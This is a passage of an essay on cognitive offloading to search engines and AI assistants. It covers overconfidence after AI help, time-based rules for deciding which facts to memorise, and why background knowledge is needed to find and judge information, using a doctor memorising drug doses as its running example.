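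Another of Ward's experiments avoids this problem. PsyPost's *people attribute information they found online to their own memory* reports that people were less confident if they had to write down their own answer before looking it up. Writing an answer first shows people what they can recall before they see the answer online.

PsyPost also describes a test of whether people remember where an answer came from. Participants first answered 50 questions using either Google or Wikipedia. They then saw those questions mixed with 20 new ones and said whether they had answered each from their own knowledge or from the internet. Google users made more mistakes, and more often said they had known something they had found online. Ward attributes this to how seamlessly Google delivers answers. But Wikipedia users may also have remembered the source better because an encyclopaedia article is more memorable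 than a line in a list of results, regardless of how long the search took.

Work by Sean Stone and Benjamin Storm gives the speed explanation some independent support. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) summarises their finding that people used the speed of an internet search to judge how well they would later retrieve the same information themselves.

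However, speed can't be the only cause, since Fisher's searchers became more confident even when they found no answer. *Too humble for words* cites research in which people rated their own ability to explain natural phenomena higher merely because someone had told them that experts understood the phenomena, even though they had retrieved nothing themselves. People seem to have a general tendency to count what their community knows as partly their own, and an easy search seems to strengthen it.

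### Estimating one's score with ChatGPT

*Doom Researching*, which offers no data, suggests that users may experience the clarity of an AI assistant's finished explanation as their own.

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. In the second of their two studies, 245 people worked with ChatGPT and 207 without it. Everyone then estimated how many problems they had solved.

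| | Problems solved | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People without AI misjudged their performance by just as much as people with it, although Fernandes and colleagues emphasise the overestimation with AI. On these averages, ChatGPT raised scores by more than three points without changing the size of the error. The error may have had different causes in the two groups. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 correct answers, but people in the first study guessed, after using it, that it would get nearly 18. Most of them described trusting it heavily, so part of their error came from overestimating the tool. A current model would probably solve far more of the problems, and a guess of 17 might then be too low.

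In the first study, the 246 participants, all of whom used ChatGPT, also estimated how many problems they could solve without it. They guessed 11.64 beforehand and 11.61 afterwards, so using ChatGPT didn't raise their estimates, although both were too high if these participants resembled a large earlier sample, which averaged 9.45 unaided. Ward found the opposite effect with Google. The difference may be because participants had to write to ChatGPT at least once for every problem, in a panel beside the question, which made it hard to forget that they were getting help. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* reports a similar result. Advice raised people's confidence in the task they were doing, but they also gave the system credit, and they seemed to judge how they would do in other contexts by their existing beliefs about themselves.

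### Playing alone after playing with help

In an experiment with the board game Othello, some extra confidence remained after people stopped using a chat assistant. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had 111 people play out the end of a game, which is won by the player with more of the 64 discs on the board. These people had help from the assistant, which had access to the best next move, while another 100 played the same position alone. Both groups then played two more positions without help.

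People who played with the assistant finished with an average of 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for those who played alone. In later rounds, which everyone played unaided, those who had been helped led by only a quarter of a disc, which could easily be due to chance. Yet they rated their success in those rounds at 2.95 on a seven-point scale, while the others rated theirs at 2.51. The assistant had slightly raised people's opinion of their play without clearly improving it. The difference in ratings was modest, though, and people had some sense of how they had done, since players with more discs generally rated themselves higher.

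Programmers seem to judge their own understanding better than Othello beginners do. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), developers rated how well they understood code they had written themselves and code they had produced with an AI model. Of 33 pairs of ratings, 18 were equal, 12 were higher for the self-written code and three were higher for the AI-assisted code. The ratings also agreed with a measure of real understanding, the time developers spent on each "mutation" (a small deliberate change to the code). Developers read code as part of their job, so they may have had more practice at noticing when they don't follow something.

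A doctor may or may not resemble the developers. *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* used diagnostic decisions, which are closer to her work, and varied how much the AI supported people's memory and judgment. Confidence matched accuracy best among people who decided without any support.

People also lose track of how much help they have had. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested 184 people and found that they misremember which of their ideas and texts they produced alone and which they produced with AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people used AI on simple tasks more often than people predicted they would. People who forget the help they had are likely to credit themselves with the result.

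### What corrects the mistake

Offering people money for accuracy doesn't seem to stop them overestimating their scores. In their second study, Fernandes and colleagues promised participants extra pay for a good estimate. Those with ChatGPT still overestimated by 3.8 points, compared with 3.5 in the first study, which offered no extra pay.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI system expressed. People who had worked with a highly confident system stayed more confident after it was gone. Real-time feedback on their performance reduced the effect but did not remove it.

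Working without the tool can be a sharper correction. One of Li's Othello players asked the assistant "where?!" and then "now?" four times, won narrowly, and rated their success at six out of seven. After two rounds alone, the same player averaged 24 discs and gave a rating of one. Li and colleagues chose this case because it was extreme, and their averages show that some overconfidence can survive two unaided rounds. However, players rated each round before learning how good their moves had been. A doctor who wrote down each dose before opening her file would see at once whether she was right, with little extra work.

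### A mistake about where the mind ends?

A defender of extended cognition can deny that Ward's searchers were confused. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* considers whether a person whose mind extends to the web would be a "super-sized knower". If so, a searcher who says after a search that she has an excellent memory may be describing herself correctly, because her memory includes the search engine. On this view, the psychologists are wrong to assume that her memory stops at her skull.

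This is a reasonable reply to the ratings, because "I am smart" doesn't specify whether the tool counts. It even fits the results for the slow version of Google. Easy access is one of the trust-and-glue criteria, so a search engine that takes 25 seconds to respond is a weaker candidate for part of the mind, and its users would be right to rate themselves lower.

But Ward also asked people to predict how well they would do without outside sources, and the searchers overestimated. Their prediction was wrong whether or not Google was part of their minds. If it was, they misjudged how much they would lose without it, much as someone might misjudge how well he could catch a ball with one eye covered. The defender could add that searching had reminded them of a part of their minds they usually overlook, but that would give them no reason to expect a higher score on a test that excluded that part.

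People who used ChatGPT overestimated their performance even when asked about themselves and the tool together. Fernandes and colleagues asked them how many problems they had solved "using the AI", and their answers were too high by nearly four problems.

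## When memorising costs less than looking up

A doctor who could tell exactly which doses she knew would still have to decide which others to learn. She can start by comparing the time it takes to learn a dose with the time it takes to look it up.

### A rule for a single fact

The rule below is an illustration, and the numbers for the ward are made up. If the doctor relies on her file, she spends a little time whenever she needs a dose taking out her phone, finding the drug and reading the entry. If she memorises the dose, she spends time learning and reviewing it, but can then recall it in about a second. On time alone, she should memorise it if learning and reviewing take less time than she will save over all her future uses.

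She will also sometimes need the dose when she can't look it up, perhaps because the computers are down, or when it doesn't occur to her to look. She can allow for this by multiplying the chance that it happens by the harm it would do, which gives an expected cost. The whole rule is then:

> Memorise a fact if the cost of learning and reviewing it < (number of future uses × time saved per use) + expected cost of lacking it

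The table shows how long she would spend looking up a dose over five years if she worked 50 weeks a year. It compares a file that takes 40 seconds to consult with a faster tool that takes ten, and leaves out the second or so that recall takes.

| How often she needs the dose | Uses in five years | Total at 40 seconds each | Total at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times a week | 750 | 500 minutes | 125 minutes |
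| Once a month | 60 | 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Twice a year | 10 | 6.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Every other year | 2.5 on average | 1.7 minutes | 0.4 minutes |

If each lookup takes 40 seconds, she would spend more than eight hours looking up the most common dose and less than two minutes looking up the rarest. To decide whether to memorise a dose, she also needs to know how long it takes to learn and retain it. A hospital that pays for her study time faces the same trade-off.

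### What it costs to keep a fact

People soon forget most of what they learn in a single sitting, so most of the time needed to memorise a fact goes into reviewing it. Spaced repetition reduces this time by spreading the reviews out. The learner answers the same question after a few days, then weeks, then months and eventually years. Programs such as Anki and Mnemosyne schedule the reviews, because people find it hard to notice when they are about to forget something.

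Gwern's review *Spaced Repetition for Efficient Learning* describes a 1987 study in which Harry Bahrick and Elizabeth Phelps had people practise 50 Spanish words in seven or eight sessions. Eight years later, people whose sessions had been a few minutes apart recalled 6% of the words, compared with 8% for those who had practised a day apart and 15% for those who had practised 30 days apart. Lengthening the interval from a few minutes to 30 days therefore more than doubled recall with about the same number of sessions. But 15% is still low, so a doctor who wants to be sure of remembering a dose in eight years will have to keep reviewing it.

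Gwern estimates that in year *n* one flashcard takes an average of 1/500 × *n*^(−1.5) + 1/30,000 minutes per day. The first term shrinks quickly as the reviews get further apart, and the second stays constant. The total over 20 years is 1.8 minutes. He suspects that the formula is optimistic, or that most people write poor flashcards, so he allows five minutes. He calls this doubling, though it is nearer to tripling. One line of his working also has 1/3,000 in place of 1/30,000, which would raise the total to about four minutes, still within his allowance. His five-minute rule is to memorise a fact if looking it up or not knowing it would lose more than five minutes over a lifetime. He advises against spaced repetition for anything needed within five days, because cramming works well enough for that.

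In *Augmenting Long-term Memory* (2018), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen says he memorises a fact if doing so seems worth ten minutes of his future time. He estimates that learning a card takes four to seven minutes in total with Anki, compared with over two hours with ordinary flashcards, so the ten-minute threshold leaves a margin. He also memorises facts that seem striking, without estimating whether they meet the threshold.

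Both rules rest on estimates by enthusiasts, but the results for the doses the doctor needs most and least often don't depend on the exact figure. At 40 seconds a look-up, both rules favour memorising the dose she needs three times a week and the one she needs monthly. Neither favours memorising the dose she needs every other year, on time alone. The rules disagree only about the dose she needs twice a year. If she had to spend two hours per fact on ordinary flashcards, the monthly dose wouldn't be worth memorising either. A faster look-up tool also raises the number of look-ups needed to justify memorising, since five minutes is enough for seven or eight look-ups at 40 seconds each but 30 at ten seconds.

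The rare dose is a closer call. If the formula is right, memorising the dose would take her 1.3 minutes over five years, slightly less than the 1.7 minutes she would spend looking it up. But saving about 20 seconds would hardly justify writing the card.

These estimates also depend on her keeping up the habit. Gwern spends just under 20 minutes a day reviewing 90 or 100 cards from a collection of more than 18,300. He observes that beginners often add material they don't care about, skip their reviews, face a growing backlog and give up. Someone who gives up after a month will forget much of what they spent that time learning.

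The doctor may not need a flashcard for the dose she prescribes most often, because each prescription serves as a review if she tries to recall the dose before opening her file. Spaced repetition is most useful to her for doses that she rarely needs but must remember when she does.

### When looking up is no help

Suppose the dose she needs every other year is for an antidote, and there is a 1 in 20 chance over the five years that she will need it while the computers are down. Finding it some other way would then take her two hours, so the expected delay from not knowing it is a twentieth of 120 minutes, or six minutes. Adding the 1.7 minutes of ordinary look-ups brings the total to 7.7 minutes, so the antidote passes the five-minute rule. For a drug that nobody needs in a hurry, the same failure might mean only a ten-minute call to the pharmacist. That adds just half a minute to the expected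 time, so the dose can stay in the file.

Minutes are a poor measure if the patient might die while she looks up the dose. But she doesn't need to put an exact value on a life to see that a few minutes spent reviewing it are worthwhile, even if she is very unlikely to need the dose in such an emergency.

Not thinking to look something up is a different problem from slow searching, and a faster search engine would not solve it. If a doctor has never heard that two common drugs are dangerous together, she has no reason to search for the warning, even though she could find it in ten seconds. Software that warned her without being asked would help.

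### Knowing the dose and checking it anyway

The rule does not yet account for memory errors. Suppose she recalls the common dose correctly 99 times out of 100. Over 750 prescriptions, she would get it wrong seven or eight times. Checking her file every time would take the 500 minutes that memorising was supposed to save, or about 67 minutes for each mistake she caught. She should check if a mistake could injure a patient, but not if it would only mean rewriting a form.

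Memorising the dose of a dangerous drug may save a doctor no time, but it can still be worth five minutes. She will know the dose when she can't look it up, and when she can, she can compare what she remembers with what she reads on the screen. A doctor who expects 0.5 milligrams is much more likely to notice if she misreads it as 5.

An experiment with video recorders gives this idea some support. Gray and Fu (2004), in *Soft constraints in interactive behavior*, had 72 students set a simulated recorder to tape four television programmes. For each one, the students had to enter the channel, the day and the start and end times, and they repeated the task until they had got it right twice in a row. The details were always available on the screen:

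- One group could see them throughout, and needed only to glance down.
- Another group had to move the mouse and click on a grey box to uncover each detail.
- The third group had to memorise the details and pass a test on them before every attempt. They could still uncover them by clicking, but almost never did.

The students who had memorised the details needed significantly fewer attempts than the other groups. The others could have done as well by comparing the recorder's settings with the details on the screen before finishing. Gray and Fu infer that people are more likely to check their work when they can do it from memory. They didn't observe this checking directly, but it would explain why students with perfect information in front of them made avoidable mistakes. The number of attempts also leaves out the time spent memorising, so knowing the details prevented errors but may not have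 saved time overall.

### How a short delay changes what people do

The doctor can work through the rule at her desk, but people usually decide whether to look something up in less time than the calculation would take. Gray and Fu think people make these small choices without deliberating, by taking whichever route is quickest at that moment. They estimate that a glance at the details took half a second and a click between 1 and 1.5 seconds. Recalling a half-learned detail takes between half a second and a second, so the students with grey boxes could often save time by trusting a shaky memory instead of clicking.

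The students' behaviour fits this account fairly well. Those with grey boxes uncovered an average of 1.3 details for each programme they set correctly. The researchers tracked the eyes of eight further students who could see everything, and these students looked about four times as often. In successful attempts, 75% of the students with grey boxes abandoned at least one setting halfway and had to come back to it, compared with 50% of those who could glance and 42% of those who had memorised the details. However, the students with grey boxes didn't differ significantly from those who could glance in how many attempts they needed. The extra fraction of a second clearly made people look less, but the evidence that it made them fail more is weaker.

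In *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis*, Gray, Sims and colleagues (2006) varied the delay more widely. Students copied patterns of eight coloured blocks and had to wait between zero and 3.2 seconds, depending on their group, before each look at the original.

| | No delay | 3.2-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Looks per pattern | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Length of the first look | 1.6 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| Blocks placed correctly after the first look | 2.0 | 3.6 |

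Students in Grinschgl's study, who copied pictures, responded to a two-second wait in the same way. Results for the four groups with intermediate delays also followed the order of the delays, which suggests that people adjust gradually as looking takes longer.

Researchers disagree about whether people are trying to save time or memory. In an earlier version of the block task, Dana Ballard and colleagues found that people preferred to look twice for each block, once for its colour and once for its position. This took 3 seconds, while remembering both from one look took 1.5, which suggests that people will take longer to avoid relying on memory. Gray and colleagues reply that people used the faster method only for the last few blocks, when they had seen the pattern repeatedly and may have learned it. They argue that people are just trying to save time, whether it is spent looking or remembering.

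If they are right, people will do well only where the quickest next step is also the best plan. A doctor in a hurry may trust a half-remembered dose to save a few seconds and risk a mistake that takes far longer to correct. She may also look up the same dose 750 times, because each time looking it up is quicker than learning it. Designers can use this tendency too. In *Improving Memory after Interruption*, Morgan, Patrick and colleagues (2009) experimented with making information harder to reach so that people would memorise more of it and resume their work more easily after an interruption.

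### Which items people choose to save

People choose better when they have a moment to decide. Hu and colleagues had participants learn lists of 40 word pairs and let them save up to half of each list on a computer. Half of the pairs were easy, because the words were related, and half were hard. In the first experiment, 27 people saved 75% of the hard pairs and 15% of the easy ones. In two repetitions, participants saved 77% of the hard pairs and 12% of the easy ones, then 71% and 8%.

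Saving a pair only let people ask later for the first two letters of the answer, on questions where the experimenters allowed it. They gained 20 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost three for asking for the hint. Because a correct answer scored 40 points more than a wrong one, a hint raised their expected score if it increased the chance of a correct answer by more than 7.5 percentage points. People mostly asked when their memory of a pair was weak, and they asked more often when they were less confident.

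This agrees with the rule, which favours leaving a fact in the tool if it is hard to learn. But every pair in the experiment was worth the same number of points and came up once, so the results can't show whether people also consider how often they will need a fact or how much harm they would do without it. For the doctor, those two factors matter more than how hard the fact is to learn.

It is also unclear whether the people who most need a tool use it most. In *Offloading items from memory*, Morrison and Richmond (2020) read lists of two to ten letters to 114 people, who had to repeat them in order. People did better when they could write the letters down, especially on the longer lists. Those with poorer memories didn't write more often than the others or gain more from it. However, an earlier study by Risko and Dunn found that people who did worse unaided wrote things down more.

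### Too many reminders

A doctor also has to remember to do things, such as repeating a blood test at four o'clock. For this kind of task, researchers can calculate exactly whether it is better to rely on memory or set a reminder. Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022), in *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, review experiments in which people drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but must remember to drag certain circles to a different side. They can keep this in mind or set a reminder by moving each special circle close to the side where it must go at the start.

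People earn ten points for each special circle they get right from memory, and fewer for each one they get right with reminders. Someone who gets 55% right from memory can expect 5.5 points per circle. If she gets everything right with reminders, she should use them when they earn her six points per circle but not when they earn her five. The researchers calculate this switching point separately for each person, from trials in which the person must use one method or the other.

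In studies that use this method, people consistently choose reminders more often than would earn them the most points. One reason may be that they tend to underestimate how well they will remember to do things. In one experiment, people with less confidence in their memories set more reminders, even though confidence was unrelated to how good their memories were. Ward's searchers made the opposite mistake when they overestimated how much they knew without Google. People seem to misjudge their memories in both directions, so the doctor can't correct for this by always raising or always lowering their estimate of their own memory.

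The tendency also varies between people. *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* reports that people with more compulsive traits set fewer reminders, and overconfidence explains only part of the difference.

Setting more reminders than the points justify can be reasonable. Gilbert and colleagues also consider the wish to avoid effort as a reason for using reminders, and a person might happily give up half a point to avoid the strain of remembering. But the points don't account for the lost practice that Setionago describes. That finding comes from students tested online over a fairly short time, so it isn't clear whether the effect lasts.

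### Facts that are worth more together

The rule has another gap, because it treats each fact as if the doctor would learn it in isolation. Gwern himself writes that "knowledge builds on knowledge", and Nielsen advises against "orphan" questions, which are unconnected to anything else the learner is studying. Knowing one dose can make a related one easier to remember, or make an error in it easier to spot. Ten related doses may therefore be worth learning as a set, even if none of them would justify five minutes of review by itself.

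## How much looking up depends on what is already known

The doctor should learn some things because she needs them to look other things up properly. Suppose she reads in the entry for an antibiotic that she should reduce the dose if the patient's creatinine clearance is low, and that she shouldn't give the drug with a loop diuretic. If she doesn't know that creatinine clearance measures how well the kidneys work, or that furosemide, which is on this patient's chart, is a loop diuretic, she could read the whole entry and still harm the patient.

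In a 2000 essay, *You Can Always Look It Up... Or Can You?*, the American literary scholar E. D. Hirsch responded to educators who wanted schools to teach children how to find information and to worry less about facts. He made the general argument that people need knowledge to gain knowledge, so a child without much of it will learn little from a reference book.

Oakley, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *The Memory Paradox*, make a similar case for the age of AI. They start from IQ scores, which rose for decades and then levelled off or fell in several rich countries. They blame this partly on schools that have moved away from memorisation and on people's reliance on external memory aids. They grant that many things influence IQ, and two trends that coincide are weak evidence that one caused the other. Their argument is stronger where it concerns what a person can do with knowledge in her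 head. Together with Hirsch's, it comes to four claims:

1. Working memory holds only a few items. Facts that a person has just looked up fill it, while facts she knows well take up little room.
2. People need background knowledge to search for information and to understand what they find.
3. People look something up only if they notice that there is something to look up.
4. People need to know a subject to judge whether an answer about it is right.

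Each of these could be true without the others, and a better tool helps with some more than with others.

### Holding several things in mind

The classic evidence about working memory and expertise comes from chess. William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) gave a master, a strong amateur and a beginner five seconds to look at each position, then asked them to rebuild it on an empty board. With positions from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master did no better than the beginner.

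His advantage therefore came from knowing chess. The master recognised a familiar arrangement around a castled king and could remember it as one chunk, while the beginner saw six separate pieces. Later experiments with more players showed that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance.

Practice can greatly improve this ability, but only for one kind of material. In 1980 Ericsson, Chase and Faloon described a student who could at first repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. After some 230 hours of practice he could repeat 79. He was a keen runner and remembered many groups of digits as running times. He could still repeat only about six letters. Memorising doses therefore probably won't improve a doctor's memory for anything else.

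Ericsson and Walter Kintsch argued in 1995 that chunks can't be the whole explanation. Experts can interrupt a task, do something else and resume with little loss, even though unrehearsed items fade from working memory within seconds. Ericsson and Kintsch proposed that experts quickly store new information in long-term memory and keep only a cue to it in working memory. An experienced doctor can connect a new blood result with a pattern of kidney failure she already knows, while a beginner has to keep the number itself in working memory.

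However, the doctor doesn't have to keep a fact she has looked up in working memory, because she can leave it on the screen. *The Relationship Between Cognitive Offloading and the Transient Information Effect* (Chen, Allen and Waterman, 2026) discusses the finding that people learn less from information that disappears before they have processed it. Offloading keeps such information available. If the doctor writes down the dosing rule and the patient's weight, she can calculate the dose without holding either in mind.

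The limits of working memory are therefore a weak reason for the doctor to memorise a single number, but a better reason to learn things she has to combine. The NSW Department of Education's *Cognitive load theory* explains that people can recall well-practised information with very little conscious effort, which leaves working memory free for something new. If the doctor has to look up "creatinine clearance", then "loop diuretic", then "furosemide", she may lose track of the question she started with. The chess experiment didn't test this, though, since it compared players who knew the patterns with players who didn't, and nobody could look anything up.

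### Understanding what the search finds

In 1988 Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie divided American seventh and eighth graders, aged about 12 to 14, into good and poor readers, then split each group into students who knew a lot about baseball and students who knew little. The students read an account of a baseball game and then re-enacted it with wooden figures on a miniature field, as Edutopia's *Research Zeroes In on a Barrier to Reading* describes.

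Knowledge of baseball made more difference than reading ability to how well readers understood a passage about the game. *Prior Knowledge, Or He Isn't Going to Pick on the Baseball Study* (Shanahan on Literacy) reports that, among readers who knew baseball, good readers understood the passage no better than poor ones. Among those who knew little about it, good readers recalled and summarised no more than poor ones. Walker (1987) similarly found that adult baseball experts with low general aptitude scores recalled more of a passage than novices with high scores.

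Reading skill still matters, since a child who couldn't read the words would have learned nothing from the passage, however much baseball he had watched. *Some context on context* (2020) connects the view that reading skill hardly matters with the idea that readers can guess their way through a text without attending closely to it. The students who knew the game probably also liked it more, and may have paid more attention. To move the figures correctly, they needed to know how baseball works, including who runs where and when, rather than facts such as the players' batting averages.

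George Miller and Patricia Gildea described a similar difficulty with dictionaries in 1987. They had children look up unfamiliar words and write a sentence with each. One child found "stir up" among the meanings of "stimulate" and wrote "Mrs. Morrow stimulated the soup". The definition was correct, but the child picked out a familiar phrase and used the new word as if it meant exactly the same thing. The child needed to have met the word before to know which kind of stirring the definition referred to. An AI assistant could supply a dozen example sentences and correct the one about the soup, but the child would have to think to ask.

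Background knowledge also affects the search itself. Ryen White, Susan Dumais and Jaime Teevan (2009) used records of web searches to compare specialists in medicine, finance, law and computing with non-specialists. In their own fields, specialists typed longer queries with more technical words, visited different sites and seemed to succeed more often. They had no such advantage in other fields, so they weren't simply better at using search engines.

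This part of the case has weakened since 2009. Someone who has never heard of loop diuretics can ask an AI assistant about "water tablets" and get a sensible reply, so she needs less vocabulary to ask a question, but she still needs that vocabulary to understand the answer. She can ask for the answer in plain words, but a plain term like "water tablets" may leave out the distinction between loop diuretics and other kinds, which is what the warning is about.

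### Noticing that there is a question

In 1979, Naomi Miyake and Donald Norman tested whether people who know little about a subject ask more questions about it. They had people learn to use a computer text editor from either an easy manual or a hard one. Beginners asked more questions about the easy manual, while people with some training asked more about the hard one. The hard manual must have left the beginners with more gaps in their understanding, but they didn't know enough to ask about them.

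A doctor who has never learned that the antibiotic and furosemide are dangerous together has the same problem, and access knowledge is little help to her. Oakley and colleagues distinguish a cue that brings back a memory from a cue about where to find it. Part of a stored memory can revive the rest, so a doctor who has learned about the interaction may think of it when she sees the word "furosemide". A doctor who knows only that her drug reference has a table of interactions has no particular reason to open it then. Oakley and colleagues point out that when a student remembers that an AI can explain photosynthesis, this doesn't activate the same brain networks as remembering how plants convert sunlight into energy. That difference doesn't by itself show which kind of memory is more useful. For the doctor, that depends on which one comes to mind without prompting.

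They also write that schemata, the mental frameworks in which people organise what they know, create expectations. A doctor who expects blood results in a certain range will be surprised by a result outside that range, and her surprise can prompt her to look something up.

An AI assistant that can read the whole chart might mention the furosemide even if she asks only about the dose. But if she has to describe the patient herself, she will include what she thinks is relevant, and may leave out the furosemide because she doesn't know it matters.

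### Judging the answer

Anyone can reject an answer that is gibberish. As ACM Queue points out, a coherent summary of a book is much harder to evaluate, because the person checking it may have to read the book first. King (2025), in *AI and the Gell-Mann amnesia effect*, describes using an AI assistant to draft texts on familiar subjects and always finding something to correct. When the question was which gluten-free flour to use for a fish batter, King accepted the recommendation of white rice flour without any idea whether it was good. (The batter was crispy but a little bland.)

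Expertise in a neighbouring field may not be enough to check AI's work. In a 2026 account published by Boston University, a writer asks colleagues for advice about work done with AI. The colleagues are computational biologists with little background in developing Python software, and together they only spot-check the output, without examining the code that produced it. The writer concludes that people can't guarantee the quality of AI's work in a field where they lack enough training.

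InfoQ's *Looks Good to Me* (2026) says that critical thinking about AI output depends on strong links in long-term memory. Oakley and colleagues agree. They used ChatGPT, Claude and another AI tool to help find research and make their chapter clearer, while taking responsibility for its accuracy. This is consistent with their view, since they know enough about learning and memory to recognise a mistake on the subject.

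*Fragments* (2026) reports an experiment that complicates the matter. Researchers drew up forty questions on contract law and had law professors and AI models write short answers for students. Professors then saw the answers in pairs, one human and one from an AI, and chose which they would rather give a student. They chose the AI's answer about 75% of the time, and flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with 12% of those by professors.

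By the professors' own judgment, a student who knew no contract law would usually do better to ask the AI than to ask one of them. She wouldn't need to judge each answer herself, just as people rely on doctors and engineers without being able to check their work. The professors were not infallible either, since their colleagues flagged about one in eight of their answers.

But somebody had to know contract law to find out how good the AI was. The student also can't tell from a low rate of harmful answers which ones are harmful. At 3.5%, about one answer in 28 would be harmful, and she would need a second source or some knowledge of law to suspect the right one.

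A rough idea of the right answer is often enough to catch a large error. If the doctor knows that adults usually get a few hundred milligrams of a drug, she will notice when an assistant misplaces a decimal point and gives the dose for her 70-kilogram patient as 3,500 milligrams instead of 350. But if the assistant says 400 milligrams, she would have to look up the rule and do the calculation to catch the error.

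### Is understanding a kind of memory?

In a 2026 paper in *Educational Psychology Review*, Ouhao Chen, Nadine Marcus and John Sweller reject the contrast between understanding and memorising drawn by some teachers, who think schools can teach understanding without making children memorise much. They rely on cognitive load theory, a theory of teaching based on the limits of working memory. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merriënboer and Paas, 2019) reviews the theory.

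Their argument depends on what they call element interactivity. An element is anything a person has to learn or process, such as a word, a symbol or a rule. Hendrick (2026), in *Is Understanding Just "Remembering in Disguise"?*, explains the idea by comparing nine French words with the nine elements of a simple equation. A pupil can learn that *le chat* means "the cat" without knowing the French for "dog", so she can learn the words one at a time. In the equation, the sign in front of a term determines what she has to do with it, so she must consider the elements together, and nine are too many for her working memory.

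Her teacher solves the equation at a glance because she has combined its nine elements into a single chunk in long-term memory. Her working memory is no bigger than the pupil's. On this account, understanding the equation consists of having that chunk and remembering it. Ashman (2026), in *Curios of the week #190*, quotes the paper's conclusion that understanding is "not a separate, independent component of human cognitive architecture".

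This fits the doctor's case quite well. To understand why patients with weak kidneys need less of a drug, she has to connect three facts: the kidneys remove the drug, weak kidneys remove it slowly, and the next dose therefore adds to what is left of the last one. At first she has to work through the steps, but after enough patients she sees the whole pattern at once.

Memorising facts doesn't guarantee understanding, even if understanding requires them. Chen, Marcus and Sweller themselves say that a novice may learn all the elements by rote and be unable to combine them. Hendrick gives the example of a student who can list facts about the First World War but can't say why any of them mattered. He adds that nobody could teach her the connections if she didn't know the facts, because there would be nothing to connect.

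The paper's advice on teaching for understanding also depends on cognitive load theory being correct, as its conclusion acknowledges. In *Why cognitive load may be less important than you think*, Bokhove (2026) advises teachers to treat the theory only as a rule of thumb because it has changed over the years.

There is some direct evidence that people can remember more without getting better at using what they remember. In *Rethinking Retrieval Practice*, Hendrick describes two recent studies of retrieval practice, in which students who learned by repeatedly recalling material remembered more of it but did no better on tasks that required them to apply it. Likewise, a doctor who has memorised doses by drilling may still not think to reduce one for a patient with weak kidneys.

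### When knowing more doesn't help

If people need knowledge to gain knowledge, those who know more before a lesson should gain more from it. Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning* by combining 8,776 results from earlier research. People who knew more before instruction tended to know more after it, with a correlation of 0.53 (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one).

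Simonsmeier and colleagues point out that such correlations would be high even if nobody had learned anything, because everyone would keep their place in the ranking. Many researchers had nevertheless taken them as evidence that prior knowledge helps people learn. Simonsmeier and colleagues therefore also examined how much people gained as a share of what they could have gained. By this measure, someone who improves from 0% to 50% on a test and someone who improves from 80% to 90% have both gained half of what they could have. The correlation between prior knowledge and this gain was −0.06, practically zero.

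The correlations vary widely around that average. Simonsmeier and colleagues calculate that 95% of them should fall between −0.69 and 0.62. In some settings, people who start with more knowledge gain far more than others, and in some they gain far less. Simonsmeier and colleagues conclude that neither "knowledge is power" nor the claim that prior knowledge has a negligible effect is true in general.

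One explanation they consider is that the same knowledge can help and hinder. A child who knows whole numbers well has an advantage in most of arithmetic but may go wrong with fractions, which look similar and follow different rules. Brod (2021), in *Toward an understanding of when prior knowledge helps or hinders learning*, replies that knowledge reliably helps only under three conditions:

- **It comes to mind.** In an experiment by Bransford and Johnson, people read a vague description of washing clothes. Everyone knew how to wash clothes, but only those who learned the topic before reading understood and remembered the passage well.
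- **It is relevant.** People find it easier to remember that a stranger is a baker than that his name is Baker, because they can imagine a baker's hat on him. Knowing somebody else called Baker is no help. Irrelevant knowledge can even mislead. Football experts who studied a list of animals that were also team names later "remembered" other teams' animals that weren't on it.
- **It agrees with the new information.** People who think of whales as fish can easily learn that whales live in the Arctic Ocean, but find it much harder to learn that they are mammals.

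Students also need what they know to come to mind when they learn. Deans for Impact's *The Science of Learning* advises teachers to have students recall their prior knowledge before new material, rather than assume that having it is enough. Learning and the Brain's *The Complex Relationship between Knowledge and Reading* describes a study in which prior knowledge improved reading comprehension, but less so as the knowledge became less active.

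These findings weaken Hirsch's argument less than they might seem to, because Simonsmeier and colleagues studied instruction, in which a teacher has usually chosen the material and explained it for people who don't yet know it. A drug reference, by contrast, assumes that its readers have had medical training. When the instruction included written material, which is closer to looking something up, the correlation between prior knowledge and gain was 0.22. When it didn't, the correlation was −0.19, though that could be due to chance. The contrast supports Hirsch a little, but Simonsmeier and colleagues found it in an exploratory analysis and know of no theory that predicts it.

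A correlation near zero is also compatible with a threshold, where people need a certain amount of knowledge to follow a lesson but gain nothing from having more. Simonsmeier and colleagues call for experiments on such thresholds. None of the studies behind their figure for gains was a randomised controlled trial, so the figure can't show what would have happened if the same people had known more.

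The meta-analysis does count against the broader claim that learning almost any fact about a subject will make the rest easier. To justify making students memorise a particular list, a teacher has to explain what it will help them do.

### What the doctor needs to know first

The doctor can ask whether she needs a piece of knowledge to look something up or to use what she finds. She needs the vocabulary of her field, because drug references rarely explain terms like "loop diuretic". She also needs to know the field's structure, including which organs remove which drugs and what happens when those organs fail, so that she can see how an entry applies to her patient. She should know typical values well enough to be surprised by 3,500 milligrams, and she should know the warning signs and dangerous combinations that should make her stop and check.

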